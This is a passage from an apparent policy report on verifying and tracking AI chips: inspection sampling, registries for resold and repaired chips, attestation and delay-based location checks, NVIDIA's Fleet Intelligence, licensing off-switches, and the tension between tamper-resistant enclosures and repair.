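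inspections = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − missing ÷ stock)

The Bureau would need 229 inspections to be 90% confident of detecting 10,000 missing chips in a stock of 1 million, or about 460 a year to have that confidence in every six-month period. CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost about $10.9 million a year, nearly all of it for staff. If the stock grew to 10 million, detecting 10,000 missing chips would take about 5,000 inspections a year, but the cost would rise only to $11.8 million.

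Shavit's estimate for a stock of the same size is far larger. Catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimates differ because Shavit assumes that such a run needs about 1,300 chips working for a month and that inspectors must catch it within a month of its end, while CNAS allows six months to find 10,000 chips. Shavit also treats all the world's owners as one pool, since a government could spread a forbidden run thinly across several companies.

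All these calculations assume that the register is complete. A chip that was never registered, or that was removed through a false report, cannot be drawn for inspection, so inspections cannot replace evidence for write-offs. The calculations also assume that every chip is equally likely to be drawn, that owners cannot predict the draw and that inspectors can tell the listed chip from a substitute. To detect substitutes, Shavit relies on serial numbers burned into the chips and on signs of physical tampering.

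A chip can also be missing for an innocent reason. If 5% of 10,000 chips fail each year and each spends two weeks (an illustrative figure) away for repair, about 19 are away at any time. A sample of 300 would then include at least one of them about 44% of the time, so an honest data centre would come under suspicion more often than one with ten stolen chips and no repairs. A registry therefore needs an entry for chips under repair, confirmed by the workshop that has them. Otherwise inspectors would spend much of their time on false alarms, and might start to accept "it's at the repair shop" without checking.

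CNAS proposed that owners post chips to inspectors, because chips are small and data centres already swap out faulty ones, by its estimate 10 to 100 times as often as inspections would require. That works for plug-in cards, but the GPUs in eight-GPU servers and GB200 racks are much harder to remove. Inspectors would probably have to travel to these systems, which costs more per visit but lets them check many chips at once.

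### Periodic and random audits

The sampling figures help test Rehman's criticism that audits under the Chip Security Act would only be "periodic". Rehman argues that owners with enough warning could move incriminating objects off-site before the auditors arrive, and notes that nuclear inspectors make both scheduled and unscheduled visits.

That argument applies to inspections that look for something forbidden. An audit under the Act would mainly look for chips that ought to be there, so an owner whose chips were missing would need to bring them back. A smuggler who had already resold them in another country would gain little from a few weeks' warning. A complete inventory, even one announced in advance, would reveal ten missing chips that a random sample of 300 would probably not detect.

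The objection is stronger on timing. If auditors come every January, chips that leave in February go unnoticed for eleven months. Auditors could instead check 300 random chips each month from an inventory of 10,000. If 100 chips were missing, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the gaps in the first month. If only ten were missing, they would have a 97% chance of doing so within a year. This would take 3,600 checks a year, compared with 10,000 for one full inventory. Random checks also give owners less time to retrieve chips they have only lent out.

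Rehman accepts that "periodic" does not necessarily mean at regular intervals. The Commerce Department could therefore probably require random audit dates or samples through regulations, without any change to the bill. According to Newsroom America, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Audits avoid much of this objection, which is the chip industry's main one, because counting stock against a list requires no new technology.

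The list itself is a bigger weakness than the audit dates. The version Rehman examined allows the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported chip, but does not require it to. Without that record, auditors might have only the operator's own inventory to check against. Neither a random sample nor a full count would then reveal chips the operator had left off it. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, and the arithmetic supports this more clearly than it supports the complaint about "periodic".

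### Chips sold before the registry existed

A new registry would start without a record of the millions of AI chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies no central effort to track them. The usual proposal is a census. Scher and colleagues would require owners of large clusters to declare them, and would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as NVIDIA and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Officials would compare the declarations with the sales records and investigate differences through interviews and inspections.

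Makers' records are a good guide to chips still with their first owner, but much less useful for a module that has passed through a broker and a refurbisher. The draft treaty's timetable reflects this difficulty. Its text gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. But under its appendix, countries are expected to register clusters of 1,000 by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year. They are never expected to register single chips.

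If the census is incomplete, a refurbisher might present an unregistered H100 years later, and officials could not tell from the registry whether a smuggler had supplied it or the census had missed it. Treating all such chips as contraband would punish honest owners and push them to trade in secret, while registering them without question would give smuggled chips legitimate records. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding owners who come forward, such as by buying their chips or offering cheap electricity at a monitored site. This could bring in many old chips, though owners would first want to know whether gaps in their paperwork could lead to prosecution.

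Governments could also recall old chips and add security features to them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a design that puts a secure processor next to the AI chip and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. It estimates one to two years for development and another year for production and fitting. Scher and colleagues think that retrofitting could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips, while relying on new chips might take four. Both of these estimates start from when the technology is ready. A recall requires physical access to each chip, so it can reach only chips that the census has found. A firmware update would be quicker and could reach chips whose location nobody knows, but owners could decline to install it unless it came bundled with security fixes they needed.

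Shavit is more pessimistic about old hardware and accepts that governments may be unable to find or retrofit many existing chips. Someone could then run a sufficiently small training job entirely on unregistered chips without the system detecting it. Shavit expects this problem to shrink as newer chips outpace old ones, but that depends on how long used accelerators remain worth running.

### Renting instead of selling

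Because scattered chips are so difficult to find, governments could try to keep them concentrated. Barnett (August 2026) argued in *The Closing Window* that governments should limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and promote cloud access as the main way to use them. This would keep the chips in a small number of large data centres that governments can track, while still letting many people use them. Barnett, who is also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks widespread dispersal may be irreversible.

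Renting out chips would make the stock account much simpler, because a cloud company can serve a thousand customers without transferring any chips. The registry would need no new entries, although the company would have to check who its customers are. Large operators also have the staff and software to report promptly.

But cloud companies retire hardware too, often in large batches. Renting therefore only delays the chips' dispersal unless the rules also cover disposal, for example by requiring companies to sell retired chips only to other registered data centres or destroy them under supervision. Either requirement would shrink the supply of used accelerators to universities and small firms, the buyers most likely to need cheap ones.

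Limits on sales would also affect people who have good reasons to own their hardware. A hospital may want to keep patient records on site, and a laboratory that uses its chips constantly may find renting more expensive. Barnett says the policy recommendations would impose "relatively small costs today", but does not estimate what this one would cost small buyers.

### Small owners and privacy

Most of the designs would exempt small owners. Shavit would exempt individuals as long as together they hold only a small fraction of the chips. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer, also on condition that this part of the market stays small. The draft treaty allows people to keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, which Scher and colleagues valued at about $500,000 in 2025. They calculate that this much hardware would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit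 above which the treaty bans training runs.

These exemptions are reasonable when chips are new and most buyers are large, but they become riskier as the chips age and pass to smaller buyers. If purchases of eight chips were exempt, 95 such purchases would transfer 760 chips without any entry in the registry. The draft treaty forbids combining exempt chips into a larger cluster, but requires governments to make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and decided against it, partly because they expected few loose chips once the census was complete. That expectation is doubtful if data centres keep selling their old servers.

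A better compromise would exempt small owners from inspections but not from registration. The registry would still record all 95 purchases. Each small owner would file one short report on buying a chip and another on selling or scrapping it, which is less work than mailing a module to a trade office and losing an eighth of a server's computing power until it returns. Someone would still have to help owners who lose the paperwork or buy from a seller who never reported. For a dealer who handles hundreds of mixed modules, even short reports would add up, and the draft treaty's 14-day wait for approval could be a bigger burden than the form itself.

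A full registry also raises privacy concerns, because it would show how much computing power every company, university and government agency has, and where. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would want that information. The stock account needs only an identifier, a holder, a location and a status such as "in use" or "under repair". Al Ramiah and colleagues would also record each chip's declared purpose, which could help detect misuse but would make the database more intrusive and more damaging if it leaked. Scher and colleagues expect military and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of their own data centres and would allow less invasive checks there, although other countries might consider this unfair.

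The legal obstacles also grow after the first sale. In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis concluded that registering new chips would require the cooperation of only two or three American vendors. Making foreign companies report every later transfer would be much harder. US law already requires licences for some sales between foreign companies, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for a general duty to report such sales. It expected that creating one would require drastically expanding American jurisdiction, and that allies worried about surveillance would strongly resist it. A registry limited to what the United States can easily require would therefore record first buyers well but miss many later ones.

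## Tests and designs for proving a chip's identity and location

Registries depend on reports from owners, and many later owners have no duty to report. If a chip could prove its identity and rough location, officials would have evidence independent of the owner's paperwork. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed combining attestation with measurements of how long signals take to travel to the chip and back. According to the paper, this method is harder to falsify than satellite positioning but much less precise.

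### Attestation step by step

Attestation takes four steps:

1. In the factory, the maker fixes a secret private key in the device and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. Later, a checker sends the device a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The device signs the challenge with its private key, along with measurements of its firmware.
4. The checker verifies the signature with the public key, then follows the certificate back to the maker.

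The challenge has to be fresh because an owner could otherwise record one valid reply and keep sending it after the chip had gone.

NVIDIA's attestation for confidential computing lets customers confirm that a GPU is genuine and unmodified before they trust it with private data. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* describes software that collects attestation evidence from H100s and newer Blackwell GPUs and verifies it through an NVIDIA service. Intel's own attestation service also supports both generations (Intel, 2026).

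A signed reply from a chip is better proof of identity than a printed label, which anyone can stick on another unit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors use serial numbers for quick screening and attestation of a powered-on chip for confirmation. But a valid signature does not show where the chip is or who owns it.

### Measuring distance by delay

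To check location, trusted "landmark" servers in known places send the challenges and time the replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the speeds as 300 km per millisecond for light and about 200 km per millisecond for signals in optical fibre. The signal has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no further away than half the distance covered:

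maximum distance = speed × delay ÷ 2

at the speed of light: 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

through fibre: 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip at most 1,500 km from the landmark, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre. If the landmark were in Singapore, this would rule out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. Ruling out places just across a border requires a much faster reply. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a reply to a landmark on the Taiwanese shore would have to arrive in under 0.9 milliseconds to rule out the opposite coast.

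Each measurement gives a circle around one landmark, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap. The circles are usually too large, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. An extra 5 milliseconds adds 500 km to the radius of a circle calculated from the speed of light in fibre. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one may come from a nearby chip whose signal was delayed. An owner could also slow the replies on purpose. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that the resulting range might cover the whole globe, which could itself alert regulators.

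An implementation guide, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes a way to get smaller circles. Landmarks would ping one another to learn how delay relates to distance on local networks, then use a maximum distance that covers about 95% of observed cases. About one measurement in twenty could exclude the chip's true location. The guide therefore proposes using the fastest of about 20 pings and flagging a chip only if suspicious results persist over hours or days.

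Most accelerators cannot carry out this exchange alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server handles it. If that processor answers the timed pings itself, the measurement locates the processor, and officials have to trust that the GPU is next to it. The guide proposes that the processor relay only messages the GPU has signed. According to the guide, newer products that combine the two are more secure because the processor and the GPU cannot be far apart.

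### Self-reported and network-based methods

Satellite positioning would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. GPS also relies on the owner's equipment to report its true position, as do inventory management tools. Network-based methods estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to. They need no special hardware, but the records they use can be wrong, and an owner can connect through a network in another country.

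*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the available methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only delay-based checks and physical inspections currently met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. These results come from a model, not field trials. CSET would still use inspections to follow up leads, and warns that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

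### What researchers have measured

Supporters most often cite a demonstration that used H100s. Transformer reports that the demonstration's landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, which suggests that a landmark network could use existing infrastructure. Avellar and Grunewald describe a successful but "rudimentary" H100 prototype. Neither account gives the location error or the number of sites. The demonstration shows that an H100 can take part in such an exchange, but not how accurately the exchange can locate it.

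Better measurements exist for other GPUs. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tests whether rented GPUs are where the provider says they are. It assumes that signals travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, and tests each result against 11 false locations.

| Machine | Landmarks used | Radius of smallest circle | Estimated location | False locations rejected |
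|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Continent only | 9 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |

The B200 did best because one landmark was close enough to measure a delay of 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 79 km of that landmark. In the Sofia test, the delays alone could not rule out Reykjavik. The researchers discarded a 169th landmark from the B200 test after it gave a physically impossible result, apparently because its registered location was wrong. Landmarks therefore have to be close to the chips, and their registered locations have to be correct.

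These results come from a few cooperative hosts. The implementation guide also cites a 2022 study by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz, which used 80 landmarks to locate ordinary networked computers, not AI chips, in Europe with a median error below 100 km. That is accurate enough for most large countries, but half of the errors were larger than the median.

Researchers have also tried to identify GPUs without a stored key, since someone with physical access might be able to extract one. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, used tiny manufacturing differences that affect the order in which parts of a chip finish a task. They ran the task ten times on each of 24 H200s, with two different challenges, and compared the results with earlier recordings. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and using the better of two runs identified it every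 time.

This kind of fingerprint is harder to combine with delay measurements. The task took about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation in its running time would create an uncertainty of 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km through fibre. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time has to be consistent, and that an owner who made the task run faster could use the time saved to hide a longer distance.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

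NVIDIA has since released a product that estimates location in a similar way. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets operators monitor GPUs across their data centres. TechInformed, citing Reuters, describes a program that customers install themselves, which collects data from the GPUs and times their communication with NVIDIA's servers to estimate which country they are in. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*, the location feature was to come first to Blackwell chips, which are newer than most of the accelerators now reaching the second-hand market. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that the service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge, and also monitors the GPUs' health and checks their integrity.

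NVIDIA called its Fleet Intelligence software "opt-in" when it launched, so owners could leave it off. NVIDIA also said that the software contained no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). But IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI hardware, will have to use it so that the Bureau of Industry and Security can audit the identity and location of their chips. They could still switch it off, but doing so would break NVIDIA's conditions.

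Of the data the software collects, a signed identity is more reliable evidence than a utilisation figure. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that H100s have no built-in tamper-proof log, and that whoever controls the server can reset or suppress the GPU's counters. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells the chips and runs the servers that locate them. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau run the landmarks to avoid such conflicts of interest.

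### Operating licences and off-switches

Location checks only provide information, whereas an operating licence would let a chip work only while an authority kept approving its use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related idea, often called geofencing, in which a chip determines its own location and restricts its operation in places subject to export controls.

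*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed licensing design. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would each control a simple but essential function of the chip. Each block would generate a random number, which the owner would send to the authoriser. The authoriser would return a signed licence valid only for that number, and the block would allow a set amount of computing. When the allowance ran out, the block would stop its part of the chip. The authoriser would not need to send an "off" signal, which might not reach a chip that was offline or in an unknown place.

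The blocks would take up little space. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5% as many transistors as the 80 billion in an H100. But the maker would have to design the blocks into new chips, so they could not control accelerators already in use. Petrie leaves open who would decide which uses to approve, but suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement.

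This design would affect refurbishers more than the first owner. Each block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A cloud company might run a chip for months without a restart, but a workshop would need new licences every time it switched on a module to test it. If the authoriser refused to license chips with incomplete paperwork, the workshop could not find out whether those modules worked.

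One variant would also limit a chip's life, because each licence would permanently use up one bit of memory. Petrie estimates that 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licences over five years. At that rate, the chip would stop accepting licences after about five and a half years, and sooner if its owner restarted it often. The main design has no such limit, but if the authoriser lost every copy of its keys, all the chips that relied on them would stop working permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

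### Who enrols a chip after resale

When a chip is resold, its key stays valid, but someone has to record its new expected location, and the new owner has to connect the chip to the landmarks and let their signals through its own firewall. The implementation guide would require owners to report resale and decommissioning, but it doesn't say whether the seller or the buyer should report a resale. CSET proposes making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and checking it, even after several sales. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

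A central body would have an advantage over a chain of owners because it would still be there when a broker closed or lost its records. But it would need to be told about each sale, so location verification would still depend partly on the reports it was supposed to replace. If a used server moved from Penang to São Paulo without a report, the landmarks could reveal the move as soon as the new owner connected it. They would probably not detect a sale to another company in Penang, even one that needed a US licence, because an estimate accurate to 50 km cannot distinguish two data centres in the same city.

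Servers sold to a buyer who does not run Fleet Intelligence would disappear from that system altogether, possibly after a perfectly legal sale.

### When the maker ends support

Anyone with the maker's public certificates can check an old signature, even if the maker has closed its verification service. But the checker also needs up-to-date lists of approved firmware and of keys that are no longer trustworthy, and someone has to keep the landmarks running. An independent body could maintain the lists and run the landmarks if the maker handed over the necessary information.

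Avellar and Grunewald expect chip manufacturers to add delay-based verification through a firmware update. A second owner without a support contract might not receive the update, and an independent body could not easily write one, because a chip may accept only firmware signed by its maker. A law that applied to resales could therefore leave the seller of an old accelerator dependent on a manufacturer that no longer supports the chip. These sellers would need another way to comply, such as an audit.

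### What silence means

Delay-based checks work only when a chip is switched on and connected, so, as Avellar and Grunewald note, they cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. A chip that stops responding may be in transit or storage, broken, scrapped, smuggled or in an offline data centre, and the checks cannot show which.

How suspicious silence is depends on how often chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. CNAS's estimate, which it extrapolated from an older supercomputer, was 5%. In a fleet of 10,000 chips, that would mean either 45 or 500 failures a year. Suppose smugglers also took 50 chips:

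with 45 failures: 50 ÷ (50 + 45) ≈ 53% of silent chips were smuggled

with 500 failures: 50 ÷ (50 + 500) ≈ 9% of silent chips were smuggled

In the first case, investigators would have good reason to follow up on every silent chip. In the second, ten out of eleven inquiries would find broken hardware. The lower rate is better evidence because it comes from the right kind of GPU, but it represents only about five replacements a year at one centre. In either case, chips in storage would add to the silent group. A thousand chips going silent in the same week would be much more suspicious than single losses spread over a year. Owners could explain many of the single losses by reporting repairs and write-offs.

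If chips needed an operating licence to run, a chip going silent would matter less. A stored chip could not compute until someone requested a new licence, so a regulator could wait for that request instead of searching for the chip. But the lack of a request would not prove that the chip had been destroyed.

### Whether a repaired unit keeps its identity

Replacing a fan or a power component should leave the old key valid, but a replacement module has a new key that someone has to enrol. If a technician moves an H100's processor to another board, the key moves too because it is on the die, so the chip would still pass the landmarks' identity check.

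Fingerprints also come from the processor, but nobody has shown that they last for a chip's whole life. Tee and Happel list transport, restarts and temperature among the conditions that still need testing. Alpay and Alpay identify a GPU partly by how long its cores take to reach different regions of memory. A repair that switched off a faulty memory channel might change that pattern, and an honest owner could then fail the identity check.

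Tee and Happel propose recording each chip's fingerprints before its first sale. It is too late to do that for chips already on the second-hand market. A technician could still record a used chip's fingerprints, but this would only help identify the same chip later, not establish where it had been before the recording.

### The dispute over feasibility and backdoors

Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA privately told him it could implement chip tracking, although the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, objected that the tracking mandates were "untested, and potentially infeasible". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, in which he recalled the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" and said its representatives "never put anything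 in writing". NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, so Foster's is the only account of these conversations.

His account is plausible because NVIDIA had already acknowledged, according to a May 2025 report in AI Frontiers, that a system for sending limited data, including location, was technically feasible. Fleet Intelligence later gave customers such a system. It is therefore hard to defend calling the basic technology "infeasible". "Untested" is a fairer objection, because the published tests involve few machines and willing hosts, while a mandate would have to work for owners who had something to hide.

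Estimates of the time needed also differ. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald say the method could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates its feasibility as high but allows two to four years. Money is a smaller obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald put firmware development at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark figure matches the 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each that Transformer reports, but it excludes the work chip owners would have to do.

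Trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before any mandate. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the bill's supporters, calls this a "Catch-22" because nobody can test a system globally without deploying it. CSET suggests letting companies choose their own methods during a trial period, after which the Bureau would decide whether to mandate one. The trial could show whether the technology works at global scale only if it included resold and repaired chips as well as new servers in well-run data centres.

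Other critics object to location tracking itself. Hoefer's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that it would create new vulnerabilities and impose major costs on trusted American companies while doing little to stop Chinese developers. Hoefer prefers better customer vetting and tighter oversight of resellers. Some opponents compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s, with a built-in way for law enforcement to read private messages.

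Supporters reply that a location check measures only a signal's travel time, so it neither reads the owner's data nor disables the chip. They are right that this differs from the Clipper Chip. But *The Chip Security Act* overstates the bill's protection when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being interpreted as requiring one, so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily. Even without a backdoor, the software adds another network connection that an attacker might exploit. Supporters say that data centres that stay offline for this reason could use the bill's alternatives, audits and certification.

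The effect on foreign trust is harder to predict. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips after the bill appeared, and NVIDIA responded by denying they contained kill switches or backdoors. Critics fear that customers elsewhere will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, CSIS also asks whether such measures will preserve global trust in American technology. Supporters expect the opposite, because a government that can check where chips are has less reason to block exports to whole regions.

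Neither side has measured how buyers react, although NVIDIA's new requirement for overseas cloud companies may soon provide some evidence.

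## Tamper resistance and its conflict with legitimate repair

Attestation and operating licences rely on keys and circuits that a chip's owner must not be able to copy or change, even though the owner has the chip for years and can open it in private. Makers of bank cards, payment terminals and pay-television decoders have faced the same problem for decades. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson, 2020), a textbook chapter by the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, reviews how well their protections have worked.

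### Evidence, resistance and response

A tamper-evident device shows that someone has opened or altered it. A tamper-resistant device is hard to open or alter. A tamper-responding device detects the attempt and reacts, usually by erasing its keys. One product can do all three, such as a server with a seal on its lid, hard resin around its security chip, and a sensor mesh in the resin that erases the keys if anything breaks it.

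These protections affect repair in different ways. A machine with a torn seal still works, but resin can prevent a repairer from reaching a fault. If the keys are erased, the chip may still compute but can no longer authenticate itself.

The US government's FIPS 140 standard grades cryptographic modules, the devices that store and use keys, on four levels.

| Level | Physical protection | Effect on a repairer |
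|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Someone must reseal the device |
| 3 | Strong enclosure; opening a service cover erases the keys | Someone must reload the keys |
| 4 | Sensing barrier on every side; any penetration erases the keys | The core is not repairable in practice |

Buyers can misread this scale because the gap between levels 3 and 4 is huge. According to Anderson, IBM engineers had proposed six levels, and the standard kept the first three and the last. Experts could often attack level 3 devices easily. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted only four level 4 products on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. An AI accelerator would be harder to enclose than these devices because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through or around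 the barrier.

A certificate also covers only what the laboratory tested. Anderson and his students never found a way to attack the hardware of the IBM 4758, a level 4 security module, but they found flaws in the banking software that most of its users ran.

### Protection depends on the attacker's budget

In 1991 IBM sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. Those categories have since blurred, because outsiders can now rent laboratory equipment that only large organisations used to have.

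Anderson's assessment of smartcards changed with each edition of his textbook. In the first edition, in 2001, he knew of no technology that would keep out a skilled and determined attacker. By the second, defences had improved enough that an attack could take a year and over a million dollars, and might still fail. In the third, he expected the cost of cloning a card to fall through the tens of thousands of dollars, and perhaps into the thousands.

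An accelerator's physical protection changes little after the chip leaves the factory, while attackers' tools improve. Breaking it may therefore cost the third owner less than it would have cost the first. The chip is also worth less by then, so the temptation to alter it depends on whether the cost of the attack or the value of the chip falls faster.

The protection that tamper resistance gives also depends on whether one successful attack makes the next one easier. Pay-television cards often shared a secret key, so a pirate who broke one could sell many counterfeits, whereas breaking a bank card exposes only one account. Accelerators with individual keys are more like bank cards, although a flaw in their shared firmware could affect them all.

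Researchers with physical access to commercial secure processors have broken their protections in published work. Ansari notes that confidential computing systems generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. He also cites a RAND report that found the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". An H100's signed reply is therefore stronger evidence when the chip is in a guarded data centre than when nobody knows who has had it.

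### How inspections and procedures fail

Good hardware can't make up for careless procedures. Banks used to split the master key of a security module between two or three people in different departments, so that no single employee could steal it. When an engineer came to service the module, managers often gave the engineer all the parts to save themselves trouble.

Seals have similar problems. *Security Printing and Seals* (Anderson, 2020) distinguishes inspection by an untrained person, a trained field inspector and a laboratory. Forgeries usually fool the untrained person and almost never fool a competent laboratory, so the outcome depends mostly on the field inspector. In a 2006 experiment, Sonia Trujillo used simple methods to tamper with nine of thirty food and drug products, then asked 71 tamper-detection experts to pick out the altered ones, and they did no better than chance.

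Seals also break without tampering. Those on truck speed limiters often break when someone steam-cleans the engine, so the police can't prosecute a driver on the evidence of a broken seal alone. Appel's *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (2011) similarly concludes that a seal's effectiveness depends on the procedure for applying and inspecting it.

Some electronic seals rely less on an inspector's diligence. They contain a small processor that displays a new number every minute or so, and the inspector has to bring back the number from each seal. An inspector who skips a seal has no valid number to report. If the seal detects tampering, it erases its key and can no longer produce valid numbers.

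A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle AI chips to China in a scheme that included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the equipment works and examine its labels for tampering.

### What a laboratory result can show

Laboratory tests can show that a protection can fail, but not how often owners defeat it in use. Researchers choose which device to attack, and they may continue long after they have spent more on the attack than the device is worth.

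PIN mailers, the letters in which banks send customers their card codes, are supposed to reveal whether anyone has read the code. Anderson's students found weaknesses in successive versions and reported them to the banking industry in 2004. These laboratory failures probably made little difference to fraud. Anderson finds it hard to think of any real attack that the design prevents, because a thief who can steal a customer's post will simply take both the card and the code.

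Estimating how often owners alter accelerators would require inspecting a random sample in use. Suppose inspectors examined 300 units and found no alterations. The highest rate of alteration consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, would be:

if inspectors notice every alteration: 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

if they notice half: 1% ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2%

If the inspectors did no better than Trujillo's experts, a clean result would say almost nothing about the rate.

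### A guarded processor inside a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would apply tamper protection to AI accelerators. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which an enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a second processor called the guarantee processor. This processor checks the chip's work against agreed rules and signs statements about it, so a developer can prove, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed below a limit.

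If someone tampers with the enclosure, a detection system erases the secrets on both chips, including the signing key, and can optionally disable the AI chip permanently. This system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking what an accelerator has already done. But a promise about future use needs a tamper response, because an owner who doesn't mind getting caught could otherwise open the enclosure and break the promise.

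The first plans were more ambitious. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that aimed for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, required that nobody be able to bypass the checks without permanently destroying the device. It predicted that this would remove any need for chip registries, location checks or human inspections. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne were proposing to start with a tamper-evident enclosure that data centres could add to existing accelerators within one to three years. They thought states could probably compromise even the best current enclosures.

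In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also proposed the registry again, along with tamper-evident packaging for shipments and detailed tests on about one in every thousand finished devices. At that rate, testers would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000, but less than a 1% chance with a batch of eight. In April 2026, Ansari still described flexHEG as at an early design stage.

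### The technician and the intruder

An enclosure's sensors can detect that someone has opened it, but not whether that person had permission, because an authorised technician and an intruder remove the same cover and may use the same tools. Anderson calls the maintenance engineer "the difficult opponent" for makers of security modules. Banks sent a guard with the engineer, but the guard seldom understood the work.

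By about 2000, makers of the better modules had moved batteries and other serviceable parts outside a sealed core. Accelerator makers could do the same with fans and power supplies, but not with the fast memory, which shares a package with the die.

Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody ever reopen an enclosure, which is easier if each one holds few GPUs. The American supercomputing centre that had to replace about 0.45% of its A100s and H100s each year provides a rough guide. At that rate, the chance that at least one GPU in an enclosure needs replacing within five years is:

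1 GPU: 1 − 0.9955⁵ ≈ 2%

8 GPUs: 1 − 0.9955⁴⁰ ≈ 17%

72 GPUs: 1 − 0.9955³⁶⁰ ≈ 80%

At CNAS's estimated failure rate of 5%, the figure for eight GPUs would be 87%. Petrie and Aarne list the real maintenance needs of AI accelerators among the questions that still need investigation.

There are several ways to combine sealed hardware with repair:

| Approach | Cost | Downtime | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
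| Certified repairers open and reseal units | Training, audits and controlled sealing materials | Short if a workshop is nearby | Low |
| An inspector witnesses the repair and resealing | An inspector's time for every repair | Longer, because the owner waits for an appointment | Low |
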